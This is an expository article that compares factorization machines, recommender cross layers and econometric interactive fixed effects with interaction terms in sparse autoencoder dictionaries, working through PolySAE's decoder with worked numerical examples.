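# Sparse and low-rank interaction models, and what they imply for interpretability dictionaries

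## Dictionaries, interactions and the number of possible pairs

An interpretability dictionary is a long list of directions that researchers extract from a neural network to describe its internal state as a sum of separate concepts. An interaction model is a statistical model with extra terms for effects that appear only when two or more inputs occur together. The most common kind of dictionary, the sparse autoencoder, has no such terms. Economists and recommender-system engineers have fitted interaction models for decades, often assuming that the table of possible interactions is sparse (few entries matter) or low rank (a few shared patterns generate the whole table). In 2025 and 2026, interpretability researchers began to build similar terms into dictionaries. Whether the earlier experience applies to dictionaries depends on what they leave out.

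### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for tests because it takes little compute to run, this vector has 768 entries. Later layers get information about the text only through these vectors, so the vectors must contain any earlier results that those layers use.

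Single entries of the vector rarely match anything a person could name. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) describes it as the idea that a network can encode more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, as long as only a few are present at a time. Each concept has a direction in the 768-dimensional space. Only 768 directions can be mutually perpendicular, so tens of thousands of them have to overlap, but this does little damage if most overlapping pairs rarely occur on the same token.

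A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to undo this packing. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, a paper that adds interaction terms to the design, write the ordinary version in two steps:

$$z = S\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(E^{\top}x + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix $E$, adds an offset, and sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU). The step $S$ makes the result sparse; in the common TopK variant it keeps the $K$ largest numbers and zeroes the rest. The result is the code $z$, which has one strength for each feature in the dictionary, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each strength $z_i$ by that feature's fixed direction $d_i$, then adds up the products and a second offset to get $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts $E$,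 the directions and both offsets until $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$ over hundreds of millions of tokens, and the leftover $x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error. The features are learned during training, and researchers name them afterwards by reading the passages on which each one is strongest.

A dictionary has many more features than the vectors it describes have dimensions. Koromilas and colleagues use 16,384 features, with 64 active on each token. The SAEs in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) have about 16,000 or 65,000 features, with 80 or 160 active. In all of these, under one percent of the features are active at a time.

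### Main effects and interactions

Suppose someone measures the score a model gives "latte" as the next word when a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature are each active or inactive. The scores below are invented.

| | coffee absent | coffee present |
|---|---|---|
| **star absent** | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| **star present** | 1.5 | 9.0 |

The score with neither star nor coffee is 1.0. Star alone adds 0.5 and coffee alone adds 3.0, and these are the main effects. If they simply added up, the score with both would be 1.0 + 0.5 + 3.0 = 4.5. The actual score is 9.0, and the remaining 4.5 is the interaction. The interaction also equals the score with both, minus the score with each alone, plus the score with neither, or 9.0 − 1.5 − 4.0 + 1.0 = 4.5.

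The order of an interaction is the number of features involved, two in this case. A third-order interaction is the difference between the contrast with a third feature present and the contrast with it absent, which takes eight measurements to compute. Each additional feature doubles the number of measurements. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) gives the general formula for any number of SAE features.

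With an interaction, the effect of star depends on whether coffee is present. It is 0.5 without coffee and 5.0 with it, so a researcher who tests star only on texts without coffee will report 0.5.

The four cells can also hold vectors instead of scores. With both strengths fixed at 1, a linear decoder produces $b$, $b + d_{\text{star}}$, $b + d_{\text{coffee}}$ and $b + d_{\text{star}} + d_{\text{coffee}}$, so the contrast is exactly zero whatever the directions are. Koromilas and colleagues illustrate this limitation with the word "Starbucks". The network's activation on that word may also contain a brand direction that is neither star nor coffee. If the SAE encodes the word as star plus coffee, its code looks just like the code for a sentence about a film star's coffee, and the brand direction ends up in the reconstruction error. Otherwise, the SAE needs a third dictionary entry for "Starbucks".

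The third entry works because the encoder, unlike the decoder, is nonlinear. If star and coffee each contribute 1 to the new feature's encoder sum and the offset is −1, then ReLU(star + coffee − 1) equals 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. So an SAE as a whole can represent a conjunction, but it contains no record that the third feature is related to the other two.

Koromilas and colleagues grant that a dictionary with room for both parts and compounds reconstructs activations well and supports interventions, but they object that nobody can then trace how the compound arises from its parts. This objection seems stronger for some words than for others. "Administrators", another of their examples, is a stem plus endings, and a dictionary that stores it whole hides a regularity that covers thousands of words. Starbucks is named after the first mate in *Moby-Dick*, and most facts about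 the company have nothing to do with stars, so a separate entry may well be the right description.

### Two places where features can interact

In the Starbucks example, the activation vector on a token with both features differs from the sum of their directions. Features can also interact downstream, when the vector is exactly that sum but later layers respond to the two features non-additively.

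Downstream interactions are hard to avoid. Ma and colleagues prove that they vanish if the rest of the model, from the chosen layer to the measured behavior, is affine over the activations tested, meaning it amounts to a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant. But real networks contain many steps that are not affine, and a single unit that computes ReLU(star + coffee − 1) is enough to create an interaction. Most language models also rescale each activation vector by roughly its length before the next layer uses it, and the squared length of $d_i + d_j$ contains the term $2\,d_i^{\top}d_j$, which depends on both features.

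Costa and Tolooshams use this cross term to define "effective interference", which is the overlap of two directions times the average product of the two features' strengths, $(d_i^{\top}d_j)\,\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]$. They write about interactions between features, although the reconstruction they study is purely additive. These interactions are easiest to think of as downstream interactions, where the measured quantity is squared length.

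Ma and colleagues kept or removed subsets of 16 active features and recorded the model's behavior. Adding up the features' individual effects left some of the variation unexplained in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behavior they tested. Because any curvature in the response leaves some variation unexplained, the size of the unexplained share matters more than the count, and in many combinations it was small.

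Using a linear decoder therefore means assuming that features do not interact when they combine to form an activation vector, but it does not rule out interactions later in the network. Even if a dictionary reconstructed every activation perfectly, a researcher who knew each feature's separate effect on the output could still mispredict the effect of two together. The same is true of a decoder with interaction terms, because those terms improve the description of the vector but do not change how the rest of the network processes it.

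The two places are connected, though. Suppose a unit in layer 5 responds only when star and coffee are both present. Relative to layer 4, this is a downstream interaction. The unit then adds its own direction to the activation vector, so from layer 6 onward the conjunction is part of how the activation is composed.

### Counting the pairs

A dictionary of $n$ features has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ triples. For 16,384 features, that makes 134,209,536 pairs and about $7.3 \times 10^{11}$ triples. Storing one number per pair would take more parameters than the 124 million in GPT-2 Small. A decoder needs more than one number per pair, since each pair could shift the reconstruction in its own direction. At 768 numbers per pair, the total is about 103 billion parameters, compared with 25 million for the plain SAE.

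The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the dictionary's size. A dictionary of 65,536 features has 2.1 billion pairs. The SAEs in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), one for each of the 26 layers of Google's Gemma-2-2B, have 425,984 features in total, or about 91 billion pairs if we include pairs across layers.

Far fewer combinations are present on any single token. With 64 features active, there are only 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples, which a computer can go through easily. The amount of data is a harder limit. Koromilas and colleagues trained their GPT-2 Small dictionaries on 300 million tokens. If all features were equally common, an average pair would occur together about 4,500 times in that text, and an average triple about 17 times. But some features are much rarer than others, so many pairs will co-activate a handful of times or never. Any estimate for such a pair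 has to rely on data from other pairs or on an assumption. Testing every pair separately would also produce many false alarms. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate and no real interactions, the tests would still flag about 6.7 million pairs.

### Recommenders and econometrics

Engineers of recommender systems had to deal with the number of possible pairs long before interpretability researchers did. They predict whether a person will click on an item from millions of variables (one per user, one per product, one per advertiser and so on), only a few of which are nonzero in any given case. Main effects can capture that some users click a lot and some products are popular, but not whether a particular user would like a particular product. That is an interaction, and usually the user and the product have never appeared together in the data. The factorization machine, which Steffen Rendle introduced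 in 2010 and which Koromilas and colleagues cite as a precedent, can estimate a weight even for these pairs, because it gives every variable a short vector and computes each pair's weight from the two vectors.

Econometricians more often have a handful of variables and a particular question. Does another year of school raise wages by as much for women as for men? To find out, they add a product term to a regression:

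$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \beta_2 z + \beta_3 xz + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is years of schooling, $z$ is 1 for women and 0 for men, and $\varepsilon$ is what the model does not explain. One more year of school changes the predicted wage by $\beta_1 + \beta_3 z$, so $\beta_3$ is how much that change differs between women and men. An econometrician wants to know whether $\beta_3$ really differs from zero or only appears to, for example because the model treats a curved relationship as straight. For a recommender engineer, a wrong interaction does little harm as long as the predictions improve. Interpretability researchers have data like the recommender engineer's, but they need to know whether an interaction is real, as the econometrician does.

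Another difficulty is that SAE features are themselves learned in training, so they may change to suit interaction terms added to the decoder. Neither field has this difficulty in quite this form, since a variable such as a user's identity number is the same before and after fitting. Part of an interaction can also be absorbed into a redefined feature, as happens when a plain SAE gives "Starbucks" its own entry.

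### Dictionaries and neurons in late 2026

Researchers also disagree about whether a learned dictionary is the right thing to add interactions to. SAEs remain in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented a new variant in June. But Google DeepMind's team announced a turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, and a year later Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic toward nearer-term safety work. Others have gone back to neurons, the hidden units inside each layer. The field had largely given up on neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things; Anthropic (2023) cited one in an image model that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers had misread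 this evidence, and estimated that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B (counting positive and negative activations separately) have one main job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. The evidence on sparsity is less settled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations in one model, and its loss (its prediction error) rose by only 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9 percent limit to 23 models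 and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest.

A return to neurons would leave interactions only in the conditions under which each neuron becomes active. As Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the model's running state. Those contributions sum to the output of their part of the layer with no reconstruction error, so no interaction arises when they are combined. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* counts 239,616 such neurons in Gemma-2-2B, which makes about 29 billion pairs. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, each neuron's activation is itself a product of two quantities computed from the same input.

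## Low-rank factorization of interactions

### Regression with every product term

The most direct way to model interactions is to give every pair of variables its own weight:

$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,x_i x_j$$

The constant $w_0$ and the main effects $w_i$ are those of an ordinary regression, and $w_{ij}$ is the interaction weight of variables $i$ and $j$. Atarashi, Oyama and Kurihara (2021) call this model quadratic regression in *Factorization Machines with Regularization for Sparse Feature Interactions*. It suits problems with five variables, which form only ten pairs. With a million variables, the table of weights is too large to store, and most of its entries would be useless.

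Rendle (2010), in *Factorization Machines*, shows why with seven invented movie ratings:

| | Titanic | Notting Hill | Star Wars | Star Trek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | 5 | 3 | 1 | |
| **Bob** | | | 4 | 5 |
| **Charlie** | 1 | | 5 | |

Each rating is one case, in which the variables for that user and that movie equal 1 and those for all other users and movies equal 0. To predict Alice's rating of Star Trek, the model needs a weight for that pair. But the product of the two variables is 0 in all seven cases, so the weight has no effect on the fit. Fitting methods usually add a penalty on large weights, which sets this one to 0. The prediction then depends only on the main effects, which are how generous Alice is and how popular Star Trek is.

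This is the usual situation for a recommender. Rendle points out that even when a user-movie pair does occur, there is typically only one example from which to estimate its weight, because a user rarely rates the same movie twice.

### Factorization machines

Rendle's factorization machine (FM) keeps the formula but replaces the separate interaction weights with inner products:

$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \langle v_i, v_j\rangle\,x_i x_j, \qquad \langle v_i, v_j\rangle = \sum_{f=1}^{k} v_{i,f}\,v_{j,f}$$

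Here $v_i$ is the embedding of variable $i$, a list of $k$ numbers, so $n$ variables need $nk$ numbers. A dictionary of 16,384 features with $k = 64$ would need about 1 million numbers, compared with 134 million if each pair had its own weight.

Training adjusts the embeddings one rating at a time. If a rating is higher than predicted, the update adds a little of the movie's vector to the user's and a little of the user's to the movie's, which raises their inner product; if it is lower, the update subtracts them. Bob liked both Star Wars and Star Trek, so the vectors of both movies come to point roughly the same way as his. Alice disliked Star Wars, so her vector comes to point away from that movie's vector and therefore away from Star Trek's, and the FM predicts that she would dislike Star Trek.

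That guess is sensible, but it uses no data about Alice and Star Trek together. It depends on Bob having liked both movies, and one more user who loved one and hated the other could change it. Such guesses can still be useful. Rendle's FM predicted Netflix ratings with lower error than a support vector machine, an older method that usually gives each pair its own weight when it models interactions. But the weight of a pair that never occurred together is extrapolated from other pairs, and nothing in the fitted model marks it as extrapolated.

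If the embeddings are the rows of a matrix $V$, the table of interaction weights is $W = VV^\top$, which has rank at most $k$. Rendle notes that a large enough $k$ can reproduce any positive definite table (roughly, one whose diagonal is large enough). The formula never uses the diagonal, so one can raise the diagonal of any symmetric table until it qualifies, and a large enough $k$ can therefore represent any set of pairwise interactions. Rendle still recommends a small $k$ for sparse data, because there is too little data to estimate a complicated table.

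### Computing all pairs in linear time

With $m$ active variables there are $m(m-1)/2$ inner products to add up. Rendle proves that the total is available without computing any of them. Take one coordinate $f$ of the embeddings and write $a_i = v_{i,f}\,x_i$. Squaring the sum of the $a_i$ gives every square once and every cross product twice:

$$\Big(\sum_i a_i\Big)^2 = \sum_i a_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} a_i a_j$$

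The last sum is the one the model needs. Solving for it and adding up over the $k$ coordinates gives

$$\sum_{i<j}\langle v_i,v_j\rangle x_i x_j = \frac12\sum_{f=1}^{k}\left[\Big(\sum_i v_{i,f}\,x_i\Big)^2 - \sum_i v_{i,f}^2\,x_i^2\right]$$

Here is an example with three variables and embeddings of two numbers each:

| Variable | $x_i$ | $v_i$ | $x_i v_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
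| 2 | 2 | (2, 1) | (4, 2) |
| 3 | 3 | (−1, 1) | (−3, 3) |

The inner products of the vectors in the last column are 4 for variables 1 and 2, −3 for 1 and 3, and −12 + 6 = −6 for 2 and 3, which add up to −5. The identity gives the same total. In the first coordinate, the values sum to 1 + 4 − 3 = 2, whose square is 4, and their squares sum to 1 + 16 + 9 = 26. In the second coordinate, the values sum to 5, whose square is 25, and their squares sum to 13. Half of (4 − 26) + (25 − 13) is −5.

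The identity saves no work with three variables. With 64 active features, computing the interactions directly takes 2,016 inner products, while the identity takes two sums of 64 terms for each coordinate. Inactive variables add nothing to either sum, so the amount of work does not depend on the size of the whole dictionary.

However, the identity gives only the total over all pairs. Finding each pair's contribution still requires computing the inner products. This takes little compute for one token, but a search for the strongest interactions in the whole dictionary has to go through every pair.

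### Variants of the factorization machine

An FM uses the same embedding for a variable in every pair, so an advertiser's vector has to work with both users and the websites that show the ad. Field-aware FMs sort the variables into fields (user, advertiser, website) and give each variable a separate vector for each field it can interact with. The weight of a user-advertiser pair is the inner product of the advertiser's vector for users and the user's vector for advertisers. This multiplies the number of parameters by roughly the number of fields, and the identity above no longer applies because it needs a single vector per variable. Dictionary features also don't come with fields, so someone would have to define the fields, perhaps by layer or topic.

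For interactions of order three and above, Rendle gave a formula with a separate set of embeddings for each order. Blondel, Fujino and colleagues (2016), in *Higher-Order Factorization Machines*, write that to their knowledge nobody had ever applied it, since no efficient training algorithm existed. They supplied one. For a single coordinate $f$, let $S_t(j)$ be the sum of all products of $t$ different terms among the first $j$ variables. Each of these products either leaves out variable $j$ or includes it, so

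$$S_t(j) = S_t(j-1) + a_j\,S_{t-1}(j-1)$$

where $a_j = v_{j,f}\,x_j$ is variable $j$'s term, as before. In the example, the first coordinate has the terms 1, 4 and −3. After two variables, the order-one total is 5 and the order-two total is 4. Variable 3 changes the order-two total to 4 + (−3)(5) = −11, which is half of the 4 − 26 found above, and makes the order-three total (−3)(4) = −12. One pass thus gives every order up to the highest one wanted, at a cost proportional to the number of active variables times that order.

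Because computing the highest-order interactions also yields the lower-order ones, Blondel and colleagues also tried using one set of embeddings for all orders, with a separate multiplier for each order. On four link-prediction tasks, this gave much smaller models with similar accuracy. However, none of this adds data, and triples of dictionary features occur so rarely that the estimate for any one triple would come almost entirely from data on its members in other combinations.

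Variables also differ widely in how often they occur. In *RaFM*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2019) count more than 40,000 variables that appear only once or twice in a set of movie tags, and fewer than 5,000 that appear over 128 times. They argue that any fixed $k$ is too large for the rare variables, which overfit, and too small for the common ones. Their rank-aware FM gives common variables several embeddings of increasing length and rare variables only a short one. Each pair interacts through the longest embeddings whose length both variables have.

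Chen and colleagues avoid going through the pairs again by first computing the total for all variables with the short embeddings. They then correct it for the common variables by subtracting those variables' total at the short length and adding their total at the longer length. Each of these totals is an ordinary FM sum, so the linear-time identity applies. Some SAE features are also far more frequent than others, so the argument for unequal ranks should apply to them too, although the researcher must still decide how much data justifies a longer vector.

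### Cross layers

*Deep & Cross Network for Ad Click Predictions* (2017) reaches higher orders by stacking layers. The network joins the embeddings of all the variables in a case into one long vector $x_0$ and passes it through a series of cross layers, usually next to an ordinary neural network. In DCN-V2, a later version from Google, each cross layer computes

$$x_{l+1} = x_0 \odot (W_l x_l + b_l) + x_l$$

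where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In the first cross layer, $x_l$ is $x_0$ itself, so entry $a$ of the output contains the products of $x_{0,a}$ with every entry $x_{0,b}$, weighted by row $a$ of $W$. Each further layer multiplies by $x_0$ once more, so $l$ layers reach order $l+1$.

The 2017 design used a single weight vector $w_l$ instead of the matrix. *Learning Multi-Branch Cooperation for Enhanced Click-Through Rate Prediction at Taobao* (2024) gives its formula as $x_{l+1} = x_0 x_l^\top w_l + b_l + x_l$. Since $x_l^\top w_l$ is a single number, the first term only rescales $x_0$. This is equivalent to using a matrix $W$ whose rows are all equal, which has rank 1. The full matrix in DCN-V2 removes this limit but has $d^2$ entries, where $d$ is the length of $x_0$.

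The low-rank version lies between the two. It replaces $W_l$ with a product $U_l V_l^\top$ of two narrow matrices, which maps $x_l$ down to $k$ numbers and then back to its original length. For an input of length 1,000 and $k = 64$, the two matrices have 128,000 weights in total, compared with a million in the full matrix. *ML-DCN* (2026), from Pinterest, also describes an extension with several such pairs of matrices, called experts, and a small gating network that sets how much each one contributes.

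Each row of $W$ corresponds to a variable in an FM, but to one coordinate of a variable's embedding in a cross layer. The interaction of two variables there is therefore a block of numbers. After the first layer, the inputs to the products are mixtures, so a single entry of $W$ no longer corresponds to a pair of things a person could name.

### What recommenders use in 2025 and 2026

Recent industrial papers still try to improve on DCN-V2. In *DCN^2*, Škrlj, Mramor and colleagues (2025) call it a robust production baseline and present a successor that outperformed it in both offline and live tests. The successor makes over half a billion predictions per second at the advertising company Teads. One of its three changes adds a layer that imitates field-aware FMs. *ML-DCN* builds on DCN-V2's low-rank cross layers to predict ad clicks at Pinterest.

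*Deep Cross-Division Network for Product-and-Ratio Feature Interactions in Industrial Ranking* (November 2026) added ratios of features to the products. To control for model size, it compared the new model with a DCN-V2 that had extra cross layers and a similar number of parameters. The new model ranked the top ten items better on all four datasets and was 1.15 to 1.47 times as fast.

High-order interactions seem to matter less than the formulas might suggest. *LiRank* (2024) reports that two cross layers, which capture interactions only up to order three, were enough at LinkedIn. Adding more brought diminishing gains and made training and serving much slower. This is only weak evidence that higher-order interactions are absent from the data, because a recommender of this kind usually also has an ordinary neural network, which can pick up some of them.

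All of these results concern ranking quality and speed, and neither depends on the weights of individual pairs being right.

### Interactive fixed effects

Econometricians arrived at almost the same model from a different problem. They often have panel data, which follow the same people, states or countries over many periods. Bai (2009), in *Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects*, writes the outcome of unit $i$ in period $t$ as

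$$Y_{it} = X_{it}'\beta + \lambda_i' F_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

In one of Bai's examples, $Y_{it}$ is worker $i$'s wage at age $t$, and $X_{it}$ contains measured characteristics such as education. The loadings $\lambda_i$ are the worker's unmeasured skills, such as perseverance, and the factors $F_t$ are the prices the labor market pays for those skills at that age. The model multiplies each loading by its factor. In FM terms, $\lambda_i$ is the embedding of worker $i$ and $F_t$ is the embedding of age $t$.

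Main effects are a special case of low-rank factorization. With $\lambda_i = (\alpha_i, 1)$ and $F_t = (1, \xi_t)$, the inner product is $\alpha_i + \xi_t$, a fixed amount for each worker plus a fixed amount for each period.

Unlike a recommender system, which is built to predict the interactions, the econometrician wants to estimate $\beta$, for example the return to education, and models the interactions to keep them from biasing that estimate. Persevering workers may stay in school longer, and if the model omits perseverance, the estimated return to education would include the effect of perseverance on wages. Subtracting each worker's average wage does not remove this bias, because $\lambda_i(F_t - \bar F)$ remains whenever the price of the skill changes over time.

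Bai cites a case from macroeconomics in which leaving out interactions produced a false main effect. Domestic savings and investment are more closely correlated than economists expected for countries that can borrow abroad. Giannone and Lenza found that this high correlation came from assuming that global shocks affect all countries equally. It disappeared once the model allowed each country its own sensitivity to those shocks.

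Bai estimates the model by alternating between two easy problems until the values settle. Given a value for $\beta$, what remains of $Y$ is a table of units by periods, and its leading principal components (the patterns that account for most of its variation) give the factors and loadings. Given the factors and loadings, an ordinary regression gives a new $\beta$.

The factors are not unique. As Bai explains, multiplying them by any invertible matrix and the loadings by its inverse leaves the product unchanged. FM embeddings have a similar freedom, since rotating all of them together preserves every inner product. So the data can determine the interaction weights, but not whether the third coordinate stands for perseverance or any other concept. This is a serious limitation for interpretability, and overcoming it requires a further assumption, such as sparsity.

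### Choosing the number of factors

More factors always fit the data at least as well, so the fit alone cannot determine how many to use. Bai and Ng (2002), in *Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models*, add a penalty for each factor. One of their criteria is

$$IC(k) = \ln V(k) + k\,\frac{N+T}{NT}\,\ln\min(N,T)$$

where $V(k)$ is the average squared residual with $k$ factors, $N$ the number of units and $T$ the number of periods. The researcher picks the $k$ with the lowest value. Bai and Ng prove that this finds the true number as $N$ and $T$ both grow, and that the usual criteria, AIC and BIC, can fail because their penalties depend on only one of the two dimensions. In simulations with three true factors, 100 units and 60 periods, the criterion above chose 3.00 factors on average. The AIC with a penalty based on the number of periods chose 8.00, the maximum allowed.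 With only ten periods, the new criterion went to the maximum too.

In practice, choosing the number of factors remains partly a matter of judgment. Westerlund, in *On the determination of the number of factors using information criteria*, recalls that the proof still holds if the penalty is multiplied by any constant, although the chosen number may change. Alessi, Barigozzi and Capasso (2010), in *Improved penalization for determining the number of factors in approximate factor models*, treat this constant as a tuning parameter and get more reliable estimates in simulations, especially when the noise is large.

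Moon and Weidner (2015), in *Linear Regression for Panel with Unknown Number of Factors*, show that using too few factors can bias the estimate of $\beta$ however much data there is, while using too many gives the same large-sample distribution as using the right number, under certain conditions. The surplus factors have no real pattern left to fit, so they fit noise, and noise that is unrelated to the measured variables does not disturb those variables' coefficients.

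The proof makes the strict assumption that errors are independent and normally distributed, although simulations suggest that the result holds more widely. Moon and Weidner also construct a counterexample in which the errors share a pattern with the measured variable. In that case, if the model includes even one unnecessary factor, the estimate converges to the true value much more slowly as the data grow.

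Moon and Weidner test the advice on American divorce law, using data from 48 states over 33 years. Ten methods for choosing the number of factors selected between 1 and 9. Five selected 9, but only because that was the maximum; when the maximum was 10, they selected 10. The estimated effect of the reform after three to four years was 0.02 divorces per thousand people without factors, but stayed between 0.15 and 0.24 with two to nine factors. The coefficient on the previous year's divorce rate fell from 0.62 with one factor to about zero with nine. Moon and Weidner think it had only reflected persistence in the errors. They recommend estimating the model with several numbers of factors, checking whether the result settles, and erring on the high side within reason.

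Using too many factors raises the false alarm rate in small samples. In their simulations with 100 units, 30 periods and two true factors, a test that should give a false alarm 5 percent of the time did so 8.4 percent of the time when the model included two factors and 17 percent when it included five. With 300 periods, the rates were 5.1 and 5.6 percent.

The theorem does not show that a dictionary with interaction terms can safely use a generous rank. Its guarantee covers only $\beta$, the coefficients of the measured variables, and not the interactions. The proof works by showing that the surplus factors are mostly noise, which is a problem for an interpretability researcher who wants to read the interactions. The closest counterpart of $\beta$ in a dictionary would be the features' own directions, but unlike the variables in the theorem, these are not measured in advance.

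### Pairs that share no pattern

Low-rank factorization works when many pairs follow a common pattern. If a hundred users all like the same hundred movies, one coordinate can account for all 10,000 user-movie interactions. Compounds in language are often less regular. "Silicon" and "valley" together mean something that neither suggests alone, and so do "hot" and "dog", but knowing what the first pair means doesn't help predict what the second means.

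Suppose there are $m$ such pairs and every variable interacts only with its partner. For $m = 2$ the table of interactions is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&1\\ 0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

No row is a combination of the others, so the rank is 4, or $2m$ for $m$ pairs. An FM can represent the table exactly with $k = m$ because it ignores the diagonal. Setting the diagonal to ones makes the two rows of each pair identical, which lowers the rank to $m$. The corresponding embeddings for both members of pair $p$ have a 1 in position $p$ and zeros elsewhere. A smaller $k$ cannot reproduce the table exactly, since each pair needs its own dimension.

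If all 16,384 features of a dictionary paired off like this, an FM would need $k = 8{,}192$, or 134 million numbers, about as many as a separate weight for every possible pair. With $k = 64$ it could represent 64 of the 8,192 compounds exactly and none of the others. Raising $k$ adds many parameters and does not always help, because trained embeddings can collapse into fewer than $k$ dimensions.

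The FM could also give each compound a direction that is only roughly perpendicular to the others, which introduces small errors. This is the superposition hypothesis applied to pairs. In 64 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have an inner product of about 1/8 in size. That is small for one pair, but a token with 64 active features has 2,016 pairs. If all the strengths are 1, the stray weights typically sum to about 5.6, positive or negative, compared with 1 for a real compound. Training can reduce the errors for features that often occur together, but this increases the errors for those that rarely do.

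FMs also give any two variables with similar embeddings a positive interaction weight, since the inner product of a vector with itself is positive. This restriction rarely matters in recommender systems, where two users, for example, never appear in the same case. But features for "doctor" and "physician" may well be active on the same token. If they interact with the same partners in the same way, they need similar embeddings, and the FM will then give the pair a strong positive weight whether or not they interact. Field-aware FMs and the $UV^\top$ of the cross layers avoid this problem because a variable can have different vectors for its two roles in a pair.

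One way to handle a sparse table, such as one with a few thousand isolated entries, is to push most pair weights to zero. Atarashi and colleagues do this indirectly, through a penalty on the embeddings. Another is to give each important pair its own embedding. Welbl, Bouchard and Riedel (2016), in *A Factorization Machine Framework for Testing Bigram Embeddings in Knowledgebase Completion*, tried this on a database of facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. The model had to find the missing object. A standard model with separate embeddings for the three parts ranked the right answer first in 18.2 percent of cases. A model with one embedding for each combination of relation and object did so in 24.9 percent. The difference was largest for relations that had occurred with only one object in training, at 52.6 percent for the standard model and 95.3 percent for the combined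 one.

Giving a combination its own embedding is the same solution as a dictionary entry for "Starbucks", and it brings back the difficulty that FMs were meant to solve. When Welbl and colleagues did this for combinations of subject and object, 73 percent of the test facts contained a combination that never occurred in training. Its embedding was therefore zero, and the model ranked the right answer first in only 2.1 percent of cases.

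## Low-rank interaction terms in an SAE decoder

PolySAE (Koromilas et al., ICML 2026) applies the factorization machine's idea to an SAE's decoder. Every feature gets a short embedding, and the products of two features' embeddings determine how that pair changes the reconstruction. The encoder is the same as in a plain SAE, so each feature still responds to one direction in the activation vector.

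### The decoder step by step

The decoder first shortens the code. It multiplies the 16,384 feature strengths by a matrix $U$ that has one row $u_i$ per feature, which gives a list $p = U^\top z$ of 768 numbers for GPT-2 Small. Since only 64 strengths are nonzero, $p$ is a sum of 64 rows, each multiplied by its feature's strength. The reconstruction is then

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + C^{(1)}p + \lambda_2\,C^{(2)}\big(p_{1:R_2}\big)^2 + \lambda_3\,C^{(3)}\big(p_{1:R_3}\big)^3$$

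where the square and the cube apply to each number in the list separately.

The first two terms are an ordinary linear decoder in which feature $i$ has the direction $d_i = C^{(1)}u_i$. The third term squares the first $R_2$ numbers of $p$ and multiplies each square by one column of $C^{(2)}$, which is a direction in activation space. The last term does the same with cubes. Training also adjusts $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$, which start at −0.5 and 0.5. If both went to zero, a plain SAE would remain.

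A small example with invented numbers shows where the interactions come from. Let $R_2 = 2$, give star the row (2, 1) and coffee the row (1, −1), and set both strengths to 1:

| Active features | $p$ | Squares | Cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| star | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | (8, 1) |
| coffee | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| both | (3, 0) | (9, 0) | (27, 0) |

Subtracting the squares for each feature alone from the squares for both together gives (9, 0) − (4, 1) − (1, 1) = (4, −2), which is twice the entry-by-entry product of the two rows. In general, a pair contributes $2\lambda_2 z_i z_j\,C^{(2)}(u_i \odot u_j)$ to the reconstruction. A factorization machine would add up the entries of $u_i \odot u_j$ to get a single weight. PolySAE has to produce a vector, so it gives each entry its own output direction. It also keeps the squares of single features, which a factorization machine subtracts, and these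 can be mistaken for interactions.

The cubic term adds third-order interactions, but it also contributes to pairwise ones. In the example, with only two features active, the cubes give (27, 0) − (8, 1) − (1, −1) = (18, 0). Koromilas and colleagues measure a pair's strength by the length of its quadratic direction alone, so their rankings of pairs omit this contribution.

A standard matrix operation after every training update keeps the columns of $U$ orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and any two are perpendicular. Koromilas and colleagues argue that this prevents several columns from representing the same pattern and removes rotational ambiguity, in which different rotations of the columns fit the data equally well. The second argument is incomplete, since rotating all the columns together leaves them orthonormal. Removing the ambiguity also requires the decoder's squared terms,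 because rotating $p$ changes the squares of its coordinates and the data can then favor one set of axes over another. This applies only to the coordinates that the decoder squares or cubes, which are the first 64 in GPT-2 Small. The other 704 appear only in the linear term, where $C^{(1)}$ can undo any rotation.

### What the shared projection rules out

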